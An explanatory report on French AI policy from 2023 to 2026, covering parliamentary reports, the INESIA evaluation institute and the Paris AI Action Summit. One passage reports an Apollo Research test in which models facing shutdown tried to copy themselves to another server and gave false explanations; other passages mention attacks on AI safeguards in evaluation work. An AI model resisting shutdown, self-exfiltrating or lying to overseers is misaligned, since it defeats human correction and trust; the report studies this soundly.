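Both groups published the names of the people they consulted. Pradal and Rambaud heard Arthur Mensch and representatives of Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and three business associations. Businesses and business groups also supplied seven of the eight written contributions. The CSNP heard Meta, two French cloud companies, two industry associations, Cédric Villani and many officials. Neither list includes Institut Montaigne, Ifri, or any safety group, trade union or consumer association.

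Six people appear on both lists: Guillaume Avrin, a lobbyist for Meta, two representatives of the digital industry association Numeum and two CNIL officials. They knew the subject and were available, so they explained AI to parliament twice. Safety groups were not necessarily shut out, since CeSIA did not yet exist as a separate organisation at the time of the hearings, and perhaps nobody asked for an invitation. The committee heard far more people, and some of them may well have talked about catastrophic risk, but that would not mean safety groups were represented.

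Pradal and Rambaud also noticed that companies and officials approached their questions differently. The companies already envisaged an economy transformed by generative AI. The public bodies, apart from the CNIL, showed little enthusiasm, sent conventional answers and had barely begun to think about the effects. That probably helped the CNIL, which the deputies then chose as their preferred regulator. It may also help explain companies' influence more generally, since a ministry without its own view is likely to adopt the view of whoever offers one.

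### OPECST's report of November 2024

Parliament's most thorough work on AI came from OPECST. The governing bodies of both houses jointly requested it in July 2023, a rare step that marked the office's fortieth anniversary. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the minutes of the meeting at which the rapporteurs presented it, records that four members from four political camps began the work. One of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat after Macron dissolved the Assembly and could not sign. The three who signed, despite wide political differences, were Alexandre Sabatou of the National Rally, Patrick Chaize of the conservative Republicans and Corinne Narassiguin of the Socialists.

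*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) compares French AI policy unfavourably with 17 other national strategies, six in the European Union and eleven elsewhere. They write that nobody leads the strategy, that it shifts with the executive's announcements and events, and that the national coordinator has no real authority. They thought the government was unlikely to find the €27 billion that the committee had asked for. In May 2024 Macron had announced €400 million for nine centres of excellence in AI.

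Their comparison of computing power shows how far behind France was. The public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in one machine and planned to double that.

The rapporteurs also recommended that France learn from Finland's programmes for teaching the public about AI, the Dutch coalition of government, employers and universities with its seven regional centres, and Spain's work on collecting data in its own languages. They wanted to revive Confiance.ai, a programme that helped French industry build reliable AI into critical systems. It had cost the state a modest €3.75 million a year and stopped in 2024. Of their 18 recommendations, this one would probably have done the most for safety in practice.

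They then reviewed about ten projects for the global governance of AI, including those of the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20, the BRICS countries and China. Like de Roucy-Rochegonde, they thought there were too many. She wanted to settle the rules first, but they wanted to start by choosing the organisation, and they chose the United Nations because they considered it the only one with full legitimacy.

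Five of the 18 recommendations were meant for the summit:

- Participants should formally adopt a broad approach to AI and give up one concerned exclusively with risks. The organisers should also add education and digital sovereignty to their themes.
- The United Nations should take charge of world AI governance.
- International rules should cover the whole chain of production, from chips to applications, and draw on the work of the OECD and the European Union.
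- France should announce a European cooperation programme with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
- A deputy and a senator should join the summit's steering committee.

The first recommendation argued against a narrow agenda, but the Seoul summit had already widened it, and the French organisers had chosen their five themes by the summer.

### OPECST on existential risk

Sabatou and colleagues describe AI that surpasses human abilities as an uncertain hypothesis. Narassiguin called it "uncertain and distant" when she presented this part of the report. The rapporteurs considered the scientific basis for this hypothesis fragile, especially the "scaling laws", the observed pattern in which a model's errors fall predictably as developers add data and computing power. They also cited Yann LeCun's view that current systems lack common sense and real autonomy.

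Doubts about scaling were reasonable in November 2024, when some researchers thought that simply making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. But if nobody knows how long a trend will last, the date is uncertain, and calling it "distant" is a stronger claim. The rapporteurs also expected AI systems to become more autonomous and carry out series of actions. They presented this as useful for companies and did not connect it with control.

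The only person they named as fearing existential risk was Musk, who was also a convenient opponent. Narassiguin told her colleagues that people who share this fear often favour transhumanist solutions such as merging humans with machines. That poorly describes the scientists who were most worried. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wanted safety research and regulation. Hinton had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which Sabatou and colleagues mention in their summary as proof of AI's scientific importance, without adding that one of its winners had left Google to warn about the technology.

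They were more careful about near-term dangers. They warned that AI makes large-scale cyberattacks easier and called for secure models, risk analysis and better training for developers. Their summary doesn't discuss biological weapons.

Chaize introduced the report with Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. The quotation was an unfortunate choice for a report on technological risk, because Curie probably died from the effects of the radiation she studied.

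### What happened to the recommendations

Several of parliament's proposals resemble later decisions, but in most of these cases the decision has an older or more obvious origin.

| Proposal | What happened | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| An independent AI authority (CSNP) | Officials' draft of September 2025 divided enforcement among several bodies | None visible |
| The CNIL as high authority for generative AI (Pradal and Rambaud) | The same draft gave the CNIL several bans to enforce, and coordination to the DGE | Slight at most |
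| An ambassador to follow talks on generative AI (Pradal and Rambaud) | A month later, Macron put Bouverot in charge of the summit | Timing only, since France needed an organiser anyway |
| Penalties for deepfakes made without consent (Pradal and Rambaud) | A law of May 2024 introduced them | Doubtful, since deputies had voted for an earlier version in October 2023 |
| Wider class actions (Pradal and Rambaud) | A law of April 2025 introduced them | Doubtful, since the Assembly had voted for a similar bill in March 2023 |
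| Control of AI policy at the highest level (Sabatou and colleagues) | The coordinator was still inside the DGE a year later | None visible |
| A broad summit agenda (Sabatou and colleagues) | The summit had one | None, since the organisers had already chosen it |

The influence of one parliamentary body on another is the easiest to document. Pradal and Rambaud recommended that OPECST monitor AI policy permanently, and nine months later Sabatou and colleagues cited the law committee when they made the same request. Ten weeks before the summit, OPECST was still asking the government for two seats on the steering committee, and there is no public sign that the government agreed.

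## Why did France build a national AI safety institute, and what can it do?

Some of the parliamentarians wanted a French authority for AI, but the most detailed plan for one was Milo Rignell's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, published by the think-tank Institut Montaigne in January 2024. Two months later, the committee advised against making one body solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act. The government followed that advice, then built something close to the first half of Rignell's plan.

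### One authority or many?

As the first of two steps, Rignell wanted the government to open an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024, without waiting for a law. The centre would test the most capable models and inform the intelligence services about risks to national security. It would also coordinate French work on technical standards and help French AI firms comply with the AI Act, partly by paying the costs. Rignell wrote that this help would give them an advantage over large foreign companies, so the plan had an industrial purpose, although it was the French plan closest to the British model.

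Parliament would then turn the centre into an independent authority that also regulated. It would supervise general-purpose AI systems and help existing regulators with AI in their sectors. Rignell preferred this to an agency under the government, such as ANSSI, because he thought governments want to keep up in AI and may play down the risks if safety slows them down.

The committee reasoned that an X-ray machine containing AI is still an X-ray machine, so the regulator that knows medical equipment is best placed to judge it. If a single AI authority took over, other regulators would have less reason to learn about AI, even though it will affect all their sectors. The committee also thought that concentrating the work would make the French system less resilient. It didn't explain why, but presumably one authority's mistakes or delays would then affect every sector.

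| Function | Institut Montaigne | The committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A public centre with 50 to 60 posts, most of them for testing advanced models | Evaluators whom regulators share, plus private auditors, mainly for AI in particular uses |
| Enforcement | An independent authority for general-purpose AI, sector regulators for the rest | Sector regulators, with no single authority |
| Research | A network of scientists from Inria and other public institutes | More work on unfinished methods, such as adversarial testing and making a model "forget" data |

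The two plans are compatible on testing and research. Rignell had consulted four members of the committee (Barral, Bouverot, Tisné and Varoquaux), as well as Guillaume Avrin, Siméon Campos of SaferAI and one of Macron's advisers. The committee was therefore very probably familiar with the idea of a single authority when it rejected it.

The committee's argument works well for medical devices and recruitment software, but less well for general-purpose AI models, because no sector regulator is the obvious one to check whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus. The AI Act had already mostly settled who should supervise these models by assigning them to the European Commission, which does so through its AI Office. A French authority would have had little left to regulate in the field where Rignell most wanted one, and France mainly lacked people who could test the models.

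There was also a case for keeping testers and regulators separate. A company may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organisation that can fine it, and the British government decided that its institute would not be a regulator. But testers without regulatory powers have to persuade someone else to act on what they find.

France had faced this problem with nuclear power. Rignell pointed out that the nuclear safety regulator had a budget of €68 million, while the separate institute that gave it technical expertise had €288 million. He took this as a sign that expertise needs far more money than regulation. In January 2025 the government merged the two, despite objections that experts should be independent of the regulator that relies on their advice. Critics could have raised the same objection to Rignell's AI authority.

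### Seoul and the evaluation centre

Rignell had suggested LNE as the host for his centre because it already had about fifteen specialists in evaluating AI, supported by researchers from Inria and elsewhere. In May 2024 the government announced a centre run by LNE and Inria. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025), an article on a French IT news site, reports that the two signed a framework agreement a few days after the Seoul summit. They planned to steer research on evaluating AI risks, create tests and set up the computing equipment to run them.

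The resemblance is close, but LNE was the obvious candidate anyway, partly because Avrin had come from there. LNE says it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of robots and of systems that process language or images. That is more experience than most countries could draw on when they set up an institute. But it is mostly in checking whether a system does its job, and finding out whether a model can do something its developer never intended takes other skills.

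France had also signed the Seoul declaration on cooperation between safety institutes. Two months later, according to LeMagIT, four of the ten signatories had not named an institute: France, Germany, Italy and Australia. France was therefore preparing to join a network of institutes without having one, which explains why accounts from 2024 disagree about whether it was a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formally began in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. France joined as a founding member, ten weeks before it announced INESIA. The other nine founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. LNE wrongly writes that France joined with the creation of INESIA, although INESIA did give France an institute to represent it in the network. Clara Chappaz attended the welcome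 evening, then met American companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta, and said she had discussed their safety practices with them.

The Paris summit explains the timing of INESIA's creation better than France's commitment in Seoul does. France was about to host the other members of the network, and doing so without an institute of its own would have been embarrassing. LeMagIT describes INESIA as fulfilling the Seoul commitment, but the signatories only supported the creation of institutes, without requiring one from each country. Germany signed the same text and still had no institute when INESIA opened.

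The government gave a more economic reason in its announcement, which the IT news site Decideo reprinted as *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*. The government argued that AI will spread through society only if people trust it, so France needs tools that guarantee its safety in fields such as medicine and education. The committee had made much the same case for evaluation. Neither text treats preventing a disaster as the main reason to test AI, though the government did give INESIA a national security task.

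### How INESIA works

INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN. The government said it would do this without creating a new legal structure. PEReN is a unit of data specialists who help the state's regulators examine online platforms.

The SGDSN and the DGE steer the institute together. Each already had a close tie to one of its members, since ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN and the DGE handles PEReN's administration and finances. LeMagIT says the structure reflects the layers of the French administration but considers it logical.

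The government tasked INESIA with analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulators who apply AI law, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. "Systemic risk" here seems close to its meaning in the AI Act, because LNE calls the same task "securing advanced models".

INESIA has no legal personality, so one of its member bodies or the state has to sign contracts, hire engineers and buy computers for it. Researchers and engineers from the four members carry out its projects. The launch announcement included no budget or number of posts, but LNE says that France 2030 supports the institute. Rignell had asked for permanent funding, which would be more secure than support from France 2030, an investment plan with an end date.

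INESIA also has no power to demand access to a model, and LeMagIT expected it mainly to give advisory opinions. The British institute, too, has less formal power than people often assume.

| | INESIA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | The SGDSN and the DGE steer it jointly | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Separate legal personality | No | No |
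| Power to regulate | No | No |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers from the four members | More than 100 technical staff of its own by 2025 |
| Money | France 2030 support; no figure in the launch announcement | £100 million a year, according to Institut Montaigne in January 2024; the institute later gave about £66 million |
| Access to unreleased models | No legal right; depends on developers | No legal right; voluntary agreements with developers |

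The British institute has tested some of the most capable models in the world, even though it isn't a separate legal body and has no powers. The lack of these therefore doesn't explain why France fell behind. The British institute has far more dedicated staff, and it started with a large budget. The committee wanted France to spend €15 million on evaluation over five years, and even £66 million a year is about 25 times that annual amount.

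One advantage of the French arrangement is that its members already have skills that a new institute would have needed years to recruit for. ANSSI knows how attackers work, Inria has researchers, LNE knows how to design a fair test, and PEReN has experience examining technology whose owners are reluctant to explain it.

The weakness is that all four have other work to do. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* explains that Parliament has been slow to pass a cybersecurity law that would greatly increase ANSSI's workload. ANSSI would have to check that about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, up from six sectors now, meet security obligations. When the law passes, the agency will have to decide how many specialists it can spare for testing AI models. An institute with its own staff wouldn't have to compete with hospitals and water companies for specialists'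 time.

The structure also does not resolve Rignell's worry about independence. If INESIA found a serious fault in one of Mistral's models, it would report to two steering bodies, one of which promotes French companies. The British institute's parent department has the same double role. The SGDSN, the other steering body, has no commercial role, which gives INESIA some protection. It also prepares the defence councils, where the President and senior ministers decide on matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. Macron devoted one to AI in October 2026. A serious warning from INESIA could therefore reach the President quickly if the SGDSN chose to pass it on.

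### What INESIA has done since its launch

INESIA's members worked through 2025 without a common programme. They published one in early 2026, with eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026).

Four of the projects support regulation. INESIA will supply evaluation tools to the national regulators that will enforce the AI Act, providing the shared capacity the committee had asked for. Officials had named at least sixteen of these regulators by September 2025. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings to update the members on changes in how the Act is applied. PEReN and others will build an open-source library for testing how well software detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Viginum, the state service that looks for foreign interference online, will help them.

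ANSSI has led the fourth project, SEPIA, since 2025. The agency is collecting known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It will then develop tests, including simulated break-ins, for outside auditors to carry out on AI products. An auditor might check, for example, whether someone can trick an AI security tool into ignoring an intruder. SEPIA is about protecting AI from attackers, and doesn't assess whether a model could help them.

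Three more projects concern systemic risks as defined in the AI Act, AI agents, and France's place in the international network. The programme also includes open competitions in which French and foreign teams attempt particular evaluation tasks. INESIA also plans a shared set of test data, software and computing equipment, and wants to list many of these tools publicly as open source.

The programme is sensible and would give France several things it lacked in 2024. But LeMagIT points out that the most important results have no public deadlines. A regulator who needs a tool by a certain date can't plan on having it, and parliament will struggle to tell whether INESIA is late.

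France has also taken part in the network's joint tests. In one exercise, institutes from several countries gave AI models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French. They tested for risks such as breaches of privacy, help with crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. In July 2025, members compared ways of testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. They were trying to improve the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model was.

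In December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American government had removed "safety" from its institute's name that June. The change suited France because LNE specialises in measurement and French officials had always preferred to talk about trust and reliability. The network still lets a small institute learn from larger ones and avoid repeating their work.

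French and German officials met in Bonn on 17 July 2026 and agreed that INESIA and the new German AI Safety and Security Institute would work together on evaluating the most advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that they also want to strengthen the expertise of the European AI Office, but named no projects or funding. The same article calls INESIA a "future" institute almost eighteen months after its launch. This was probably a slip, but it may be a sign that INESIA is less well known than the British institute.

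### Does INESIA test for catastrophic risk?

INESIA's remit is broad enough for it to do so. The programme's project on systemic risks covers offensive hacking and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. LeMagIT says the project is meant as a counterweight to the developers' own analyses, because outsiders generally have to take the developers' word on the gravest dangers. This slightly overstates outsiders' dependence on developers, since the British institute had published its own cyber results by then. But unless the French government was willing to rely on British testing, it did have to take the developers' word.

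The members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and put together test data. They plan to do the same for AI agents, which matter for loss of control because they act over many steps without a person approving each one. All of this is preparation for testing, since a good test of whether a model helps with virology requires first deciding which questions to ask and how to score the answers. But developers release new models every few months and won't delay them until the French test data is ready.

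The SGDSN may also have arranged secret tests. Publishing a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon, for example, could help a terrorist. The public programme is therefore better evidence of INESIA's priorities than of everything the French state knows.

Even when its methods are ready, INESIA can test only what its access to a model allows. It can download an open-weight model and start work. With a closed model, it can pay for the same access as any customer, assign a task such as breaking into a practice network, and count how often the model succeeds. But the customer version will refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if somebody got around its safeguards. To find that out before release, evaluators usually need the developer to give them early access and a version that refuses less.

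Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, discussed this problem in November 2026. Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence"* reports his view that proper evaluation will remain out of reach if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights. Evaluators can learn a lot without the weights, but they need them to examine a model's inner workings in full or to retrain it freely. Sportisse thinks France should develop its own private tests, because developers will talk to an institute that can tell them something they don't already know. Companies cooperate with the British institute although no law requires them to, which supports his view.

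He also said few experts had expected systemic risks from AI to grow so quickly. The French government had been more sceptical than most about such risks, so it was less prepared when they grew.

Companies have since promised to make outside testing easier. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, supported the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), they backed independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, with a public directory for results that aren't sensitive. The presidency announced no timetable or penalties. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the help of the UK's AI Security Institute. Until INESIA has more specialists, developers who want an experienced government tester are likely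 to turn to the British institute first.

INESIA's most promising route to a legal right to access closed models is through the European Commission. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, require developers to give it access, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the Commission appointed INESIA specialists, they could examine a closed model without its developer's consent. The French and German governments' plan to strengthen the AI Office would be a natural way to arrange this, once they decide who will pay for it.

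## How did French actors set the summit's agenda?

The government announced INESIA only ten days before the summit, but Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, had been preparing the meeting since March 2024. Her team had settled on five themes by early July. All five match passages in the report that the committee, which Bouverot co-chaired, gave Macron in March 2024, so the committee probably shaped the agenda more than any other body. The committee's boldest proposal, a World AI Organization, did not make it onto the agenda.

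### From safety to action

Macron decided soon after the Bletchley Park summit to host one in France. Bouverot told deputies on 5 February 2025 that he had made the decision more than a year earlier, according to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). On the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), she had presented France's offer as partly a result of the committee's report. That order can't be quite right, because the committee already wrote about the summit as a settled plan. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) dates France's announcement even later, to just after the Seoul summit. The order matters because the committee knew a summit was coming and wrote its proposals on world governance for it.

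Bouverot was finishing the report when one of Macron's aides called to offer her the unpaid post of special envoy. She had a doctorate in AI from the ENS and had led both the GSMA, the world association of mobile phone operators, and Morpho, a French maker of facial recognition systems. She described the GSMA job as largely diplomacy, which was good preparation for a summit, but neither job had much to do with the dangers on the agenda at Bletchley Park.

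On the podcast in July 2024, Bouverot gave two reasons for replacing "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits, the organisers had to show they weren't meeting just to meet. The second reason is sensible but doesn't explain why they dropped "safety", since a summit on safety can also produce actions, so the first must have mattered more. In February 2025, Neuillé quoted Bouverot's words as coming from a recent interview, but Bouverot had said them almost four months before Donald Trump's election.

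France also gave India a leading role. According to the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit, India sat on the steering committee, joined all five working groups and co-chaired the one on governance. Its role as co-chair of the whole summit became public only in January 2025, half a year after the French had chosen the themes. India therefore didn't set the agenda, but its participation suited it. Bouverot said that wherever she travelled, people asked for computing power, data and training. A government that lacks all of these is unlikely to make loss of control its top priority.

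### Why the organisers left out loss of control

Nothing in the Paris programme dealt with people losing control of an AI system. Bouverot defended the omission in an interview shortly before the summit, saying there was "no evidence of that risk today". She said the British had held their summit at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, which she called "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that people around the world had since turned to more tangible effects. She said France had not caused that change but was happy with it. She wanted to start from what scientists agreed on, and said nobody could solve everything.

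The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts had published on 29 January, was the best guide to what scientists agreed on. The experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, so Bouverot was right about the present. But some thought loss of control in the following years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but grave enough to deserve attention. Governments prepare for many dangers that experts disagree about, and Bengio argued that this one called for precaution.

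The phrase "no evidence" was also too strong. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, gave several models a made-up scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes gave false explanations when the researchers asked why. The attempts failed, and an artificial test is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the test did show models acting against their operators' wishes, which is how a loss of control would begin.

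Bouverot thought about risk more like an engineer who worries about breakdowns. She recorded the podcast on the day a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world, and her host asked whether such failures put more pressure on her. She answered that chatbots were not critical systems, because one that doesn't respond is annoying but doesn't delay anyone's flight. She wanted special procedures wherever industries such as aviation used the models. The committee had reasoned in much the same way. This approach works for AI that malfunctions, but it doesn't help when somebody uses a well-functioning model to make a weapon.

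She understated France's part in changing the conversation. The committee, writing as the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, had noted that France was already stressing the benefits of AI at Bletchley Park, and it hoped other countries would converge on this position. Others also wanted a change. The Seoul summit had widened the agenda, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thought talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns.

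Some officials continued to raise extreme risks. In a memo about the summit, the French Foreign Ministry called for ambitious international work on trust, partly to anticipate deepfakes, fraud, data theft and "the most extreme" risks, but the figures beside that passage were all about fraud.

### Five themes and their envoys

The committee had proposed that the summit create a World AI Organization and make progress in four other "directions". These five proposals closely resemble the summit's five themes. The official English translation leaves the sentence introducing the four directions in French, so foreign readers could easily miss it.

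| Summit theme | Envoy | Matching proposal from the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Put AI to work for the common good |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Foster innovation and an open ecosystem |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Prepare the future of work with AI |
| Trusted AI | Guillaume Poupard | Promote safe and secure AI systems |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Found a World AI Organization |

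The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a team under the committee's co-chair chose the full set of subjects within four months. Each subject was common enough in 2024 that another host might well have chosen three or four of them. No published document states that Bouverot copied the list. In her introduction to the press kit, she mentioned the committee only as recent French work on AI.

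Tisné had also sat on the committee. Poupard had headed ANSSI, so he knew a good deal about attacks on vital systems. Varza ran Station F, where the summit's business day took place. Verdier already spoke for France in international talks on technology. None of the five was known for work on catastrophic risk.

Outsiders had much more say in what the summit's working groups produced than in the groups' themes, which were already in place when most of the consultation began in the summer of 2024. More than 700 people joined the working groups, and a steering committee with representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions met five times. Poupard's group alone included more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies.

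### What became of the committee's proposals

| Committee's proposal, March 2024 | Result, February 2025 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| A World AI Organization that sets binding standards | Support for United Nations talks and a UN scientific panel | None, because the organisers argued against a single initiative |
| A public-interest fund of about €500 million a year | Current AI, with $400 million at launch and a target of $2.5 billion in five years | Documented through Tisné, who worked on both |
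| "1% AI", a share of computing power for poorer countries | No such pledge in the declaration | None |
| An international study of AI's effects on work | A network of observatories | Resemblance |
| Common evaluation methods | A promise in the press kit, but nothing specific in the declaration | Resemblance |

The fund is the clearest success. Fortune (2025) reported that Current AI, the new foundation, aimed to raise $2.5 billion within five years, or $500 million a year. At the exchange rate Euronews (2025) used for the first $400 million, the annual amount is about €485 million, almost exactly what the committee had suggested. Tisné served on the committee, led the summit's work on public-interest AI and then founded Current AI. Nobody has said in writing that Current AI is the fund the committee proposed, but the connection is unusually easy to trace.

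Current AI's purposes also match the committee's. The committee wanted to pay for free and open AI services, independent research and innovations in fields such as health. Current AI planned to widen access to data, invest in open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Bouverot gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which depended on a public database that biologists had built over decades. Tisné told Computer Weekly that he wanted the foundation to be a "North Star" for public financing.

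The launch money was only 16 per cent of the target. Bouverot expected governments to provide half of the foundation's funds, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each. The first funders included the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and AI Collaborative, an initiative that Tisné ran, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Google was an awkward donor for a project meant to reduce the power of a few large companies, but a foundation that wants a quarter of its money from industry has limited freedom to refuse corporate donors.

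The summit's organisers did not take up the committee's proposal for a World AI Organization. Under the proposal, states and international bodies would hold half of the seats, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest groups and local areas would hold the rest. An executive of at most ten people would run the organization, and a treaty would let it set binding standards. The committee also argued that France should host it. Eleven months after the proposal, the organisers wrote in the press kit that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and that existing efforts needed coordination.

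They may have run out of time, since negotiating a treaty with dozens of governments in under a year was never realistic. The governance group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it looked for points of consensus from which to map the fields and needs of AI governance. Such a map is useful, but the committee had complained that existing initiatives only analysed, declared and recommended, and this was another such initiative. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a world AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

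Under "1% AI", everyone who invested heavily in computing power would have offered 1 per cent of it to developing countries. By the committee's figures, Meta would have had about 600,000 advanced chips by the end of 2024, so its share would have been 6,000, a fifth of what the committee wanted for all of France. Companies were competing for these chips at the time. The summit's declaration lists computing power among the things the public-interest initiative should support, but it doesn't ask any company to give some away.

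The committee had wanted France to lead an international assessment of AI's effects on jobs. The network of observatories is close to that, although the International Labour Organization and the OECD were already studying the same question. The presidency also released the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). Although Bouverot had said there should be no further voluntary commitments on safety, the organisers evidently did not object to voluntary commitments in general.

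The summit's environmental plans went beyond the committee's list. Bouverot's second priority, after the foundation, was a coalition for sustainable AI. She wanted it to standardise how companies measure AI's environmental impact and to reward efficient designs, perhaps through rankings or prizes. According to Computer Weekly, the coalition's website described its main goal more vaguely, as keeping up momentum for future summits and conferences. Climate Action reported that the International Energy Agency promised something more concrete, an observatory on energy and AI that would open on 10 April.

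### Safety in Paris

Poupard's group inherited the work of the first two summits. In the press kit, the organisers promised technical tools and common standards, and said they would address serious risks from malicious use. This agenda was narrower than the first summit's, but it covered some catastrophic risks.

The *International AI Safety Report* was ready in time for the summit. Wildeford notes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that more than 30 countries, including France, had supported it. In it, Bengio and his colleagues described growing evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks, and said that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Although Bouverot wanted to work from scientific consensus, the leaders didn't mention the report in their declaration. They looked forward instead to a United Nations scientific panel that did not yet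 exist.

The companies' Seoul commitments fell due at the summit. Several signatories only just met the deadline, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their safety frameworks between 3 and 10 February. Mistral, the only French signatory, does not appear to have published one by then. The organisers had said they would take stock of the commitments. A public comparison would have taken them almost no effort, but it would have embarrassed France's best-known AI company. In the declaration, the leaders "note" the commitments, a word diplomats use when they don't want to endorse something.

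Bouverot had a decent argument against seeking more voluntary commitments. When a podcast host pointed out that nobody checks them, she agreed and said the answer was to set standards and publish how each company measures up. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, wanted more accountability too, but he also hoped more companies would sign, especially in China, where only one had. Standards take years to write, so both approaches could have been pursued at once.

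ANSSI ran the most practical safety event, a cyber exercise held on 11 February while the leaders met at the Grand Palais. Between 250 and 300 AI developers and security specialists spent half a day working through crises that involved AI systems. Such an exercise teaches people whom to call and what to switch off during an attack, but it can't show whether a model could carry out an attack by itself.

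People who worried about losing control of AI met mostly outside the main summit. For example, a platform called Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness launched the Sunday before with support from the Future of Life Institute, according to The News International. It aimed to map AI's major risks and ways to deal with them.

### The declaration and its missing signatures

European officials circulated the final text on 7 February as one "to be adopted", in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The leaders named six priorities:

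- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work
- sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

The leaders' statement has one three-sentence paragraph on safety. In it, they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see). They did not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, 28 countries had recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

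The version of the summit statement that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists 58 countries, including China, India, Japan and Germany, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, up to 64 signatories in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, presumably because more governments joined afterwards. The United States and the United Kingdom, which between them were home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not sign.

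The American government gave no detailed reason for not signing the declaration. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety, and warned European governments against heavy regulation. The declaration also supported several things the Trump administration generally disliked, such as gender equality programmes, environmental goals and a larger role for the United Nations.

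Britain's objection was almost the reverse. A spokesperson cited the "national interest", Agence Europe reported. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think-tank CSIS, the British government thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Some people suspected that Britain was trying to please the United States, which British officials denied. Britain may have had both motives, but its complaint about security was fair, as those three sentences show. A stronger text might have won over the British, though it would hardly have won over Vance.

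### The investment announcements

The summit's largest figure was the €109 billion that Macron said investors would put into AI in France over the following years. Most of it was for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates made the biggest pledge, of €30 billion to €50 billion. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think-tank RUSI, says that France "committed" the money, but private and foreign investors had promised nearly all of it.

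Macron compared the €109 billion total with Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project that Trump had announced three weeks earlier. The two are comparable relative to population, at about $1,650 for each person in France and $1,500 for each American. Both figures were promises that investors could quietly drop or delay.

Investors were attracted mainly by France's electricity supply. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and exports a large surplus, which Macron promoted by changing Trump's "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". The investments also fit the committee's plan to build up computing power in France, although one investor, an Emirati fund, probably would have considered the electricity supply without the committee's report.

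Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion to come from private investors. Euronews reported that more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Siemens, Volkswagen and Mistral, had joined the initiative behind the private share.

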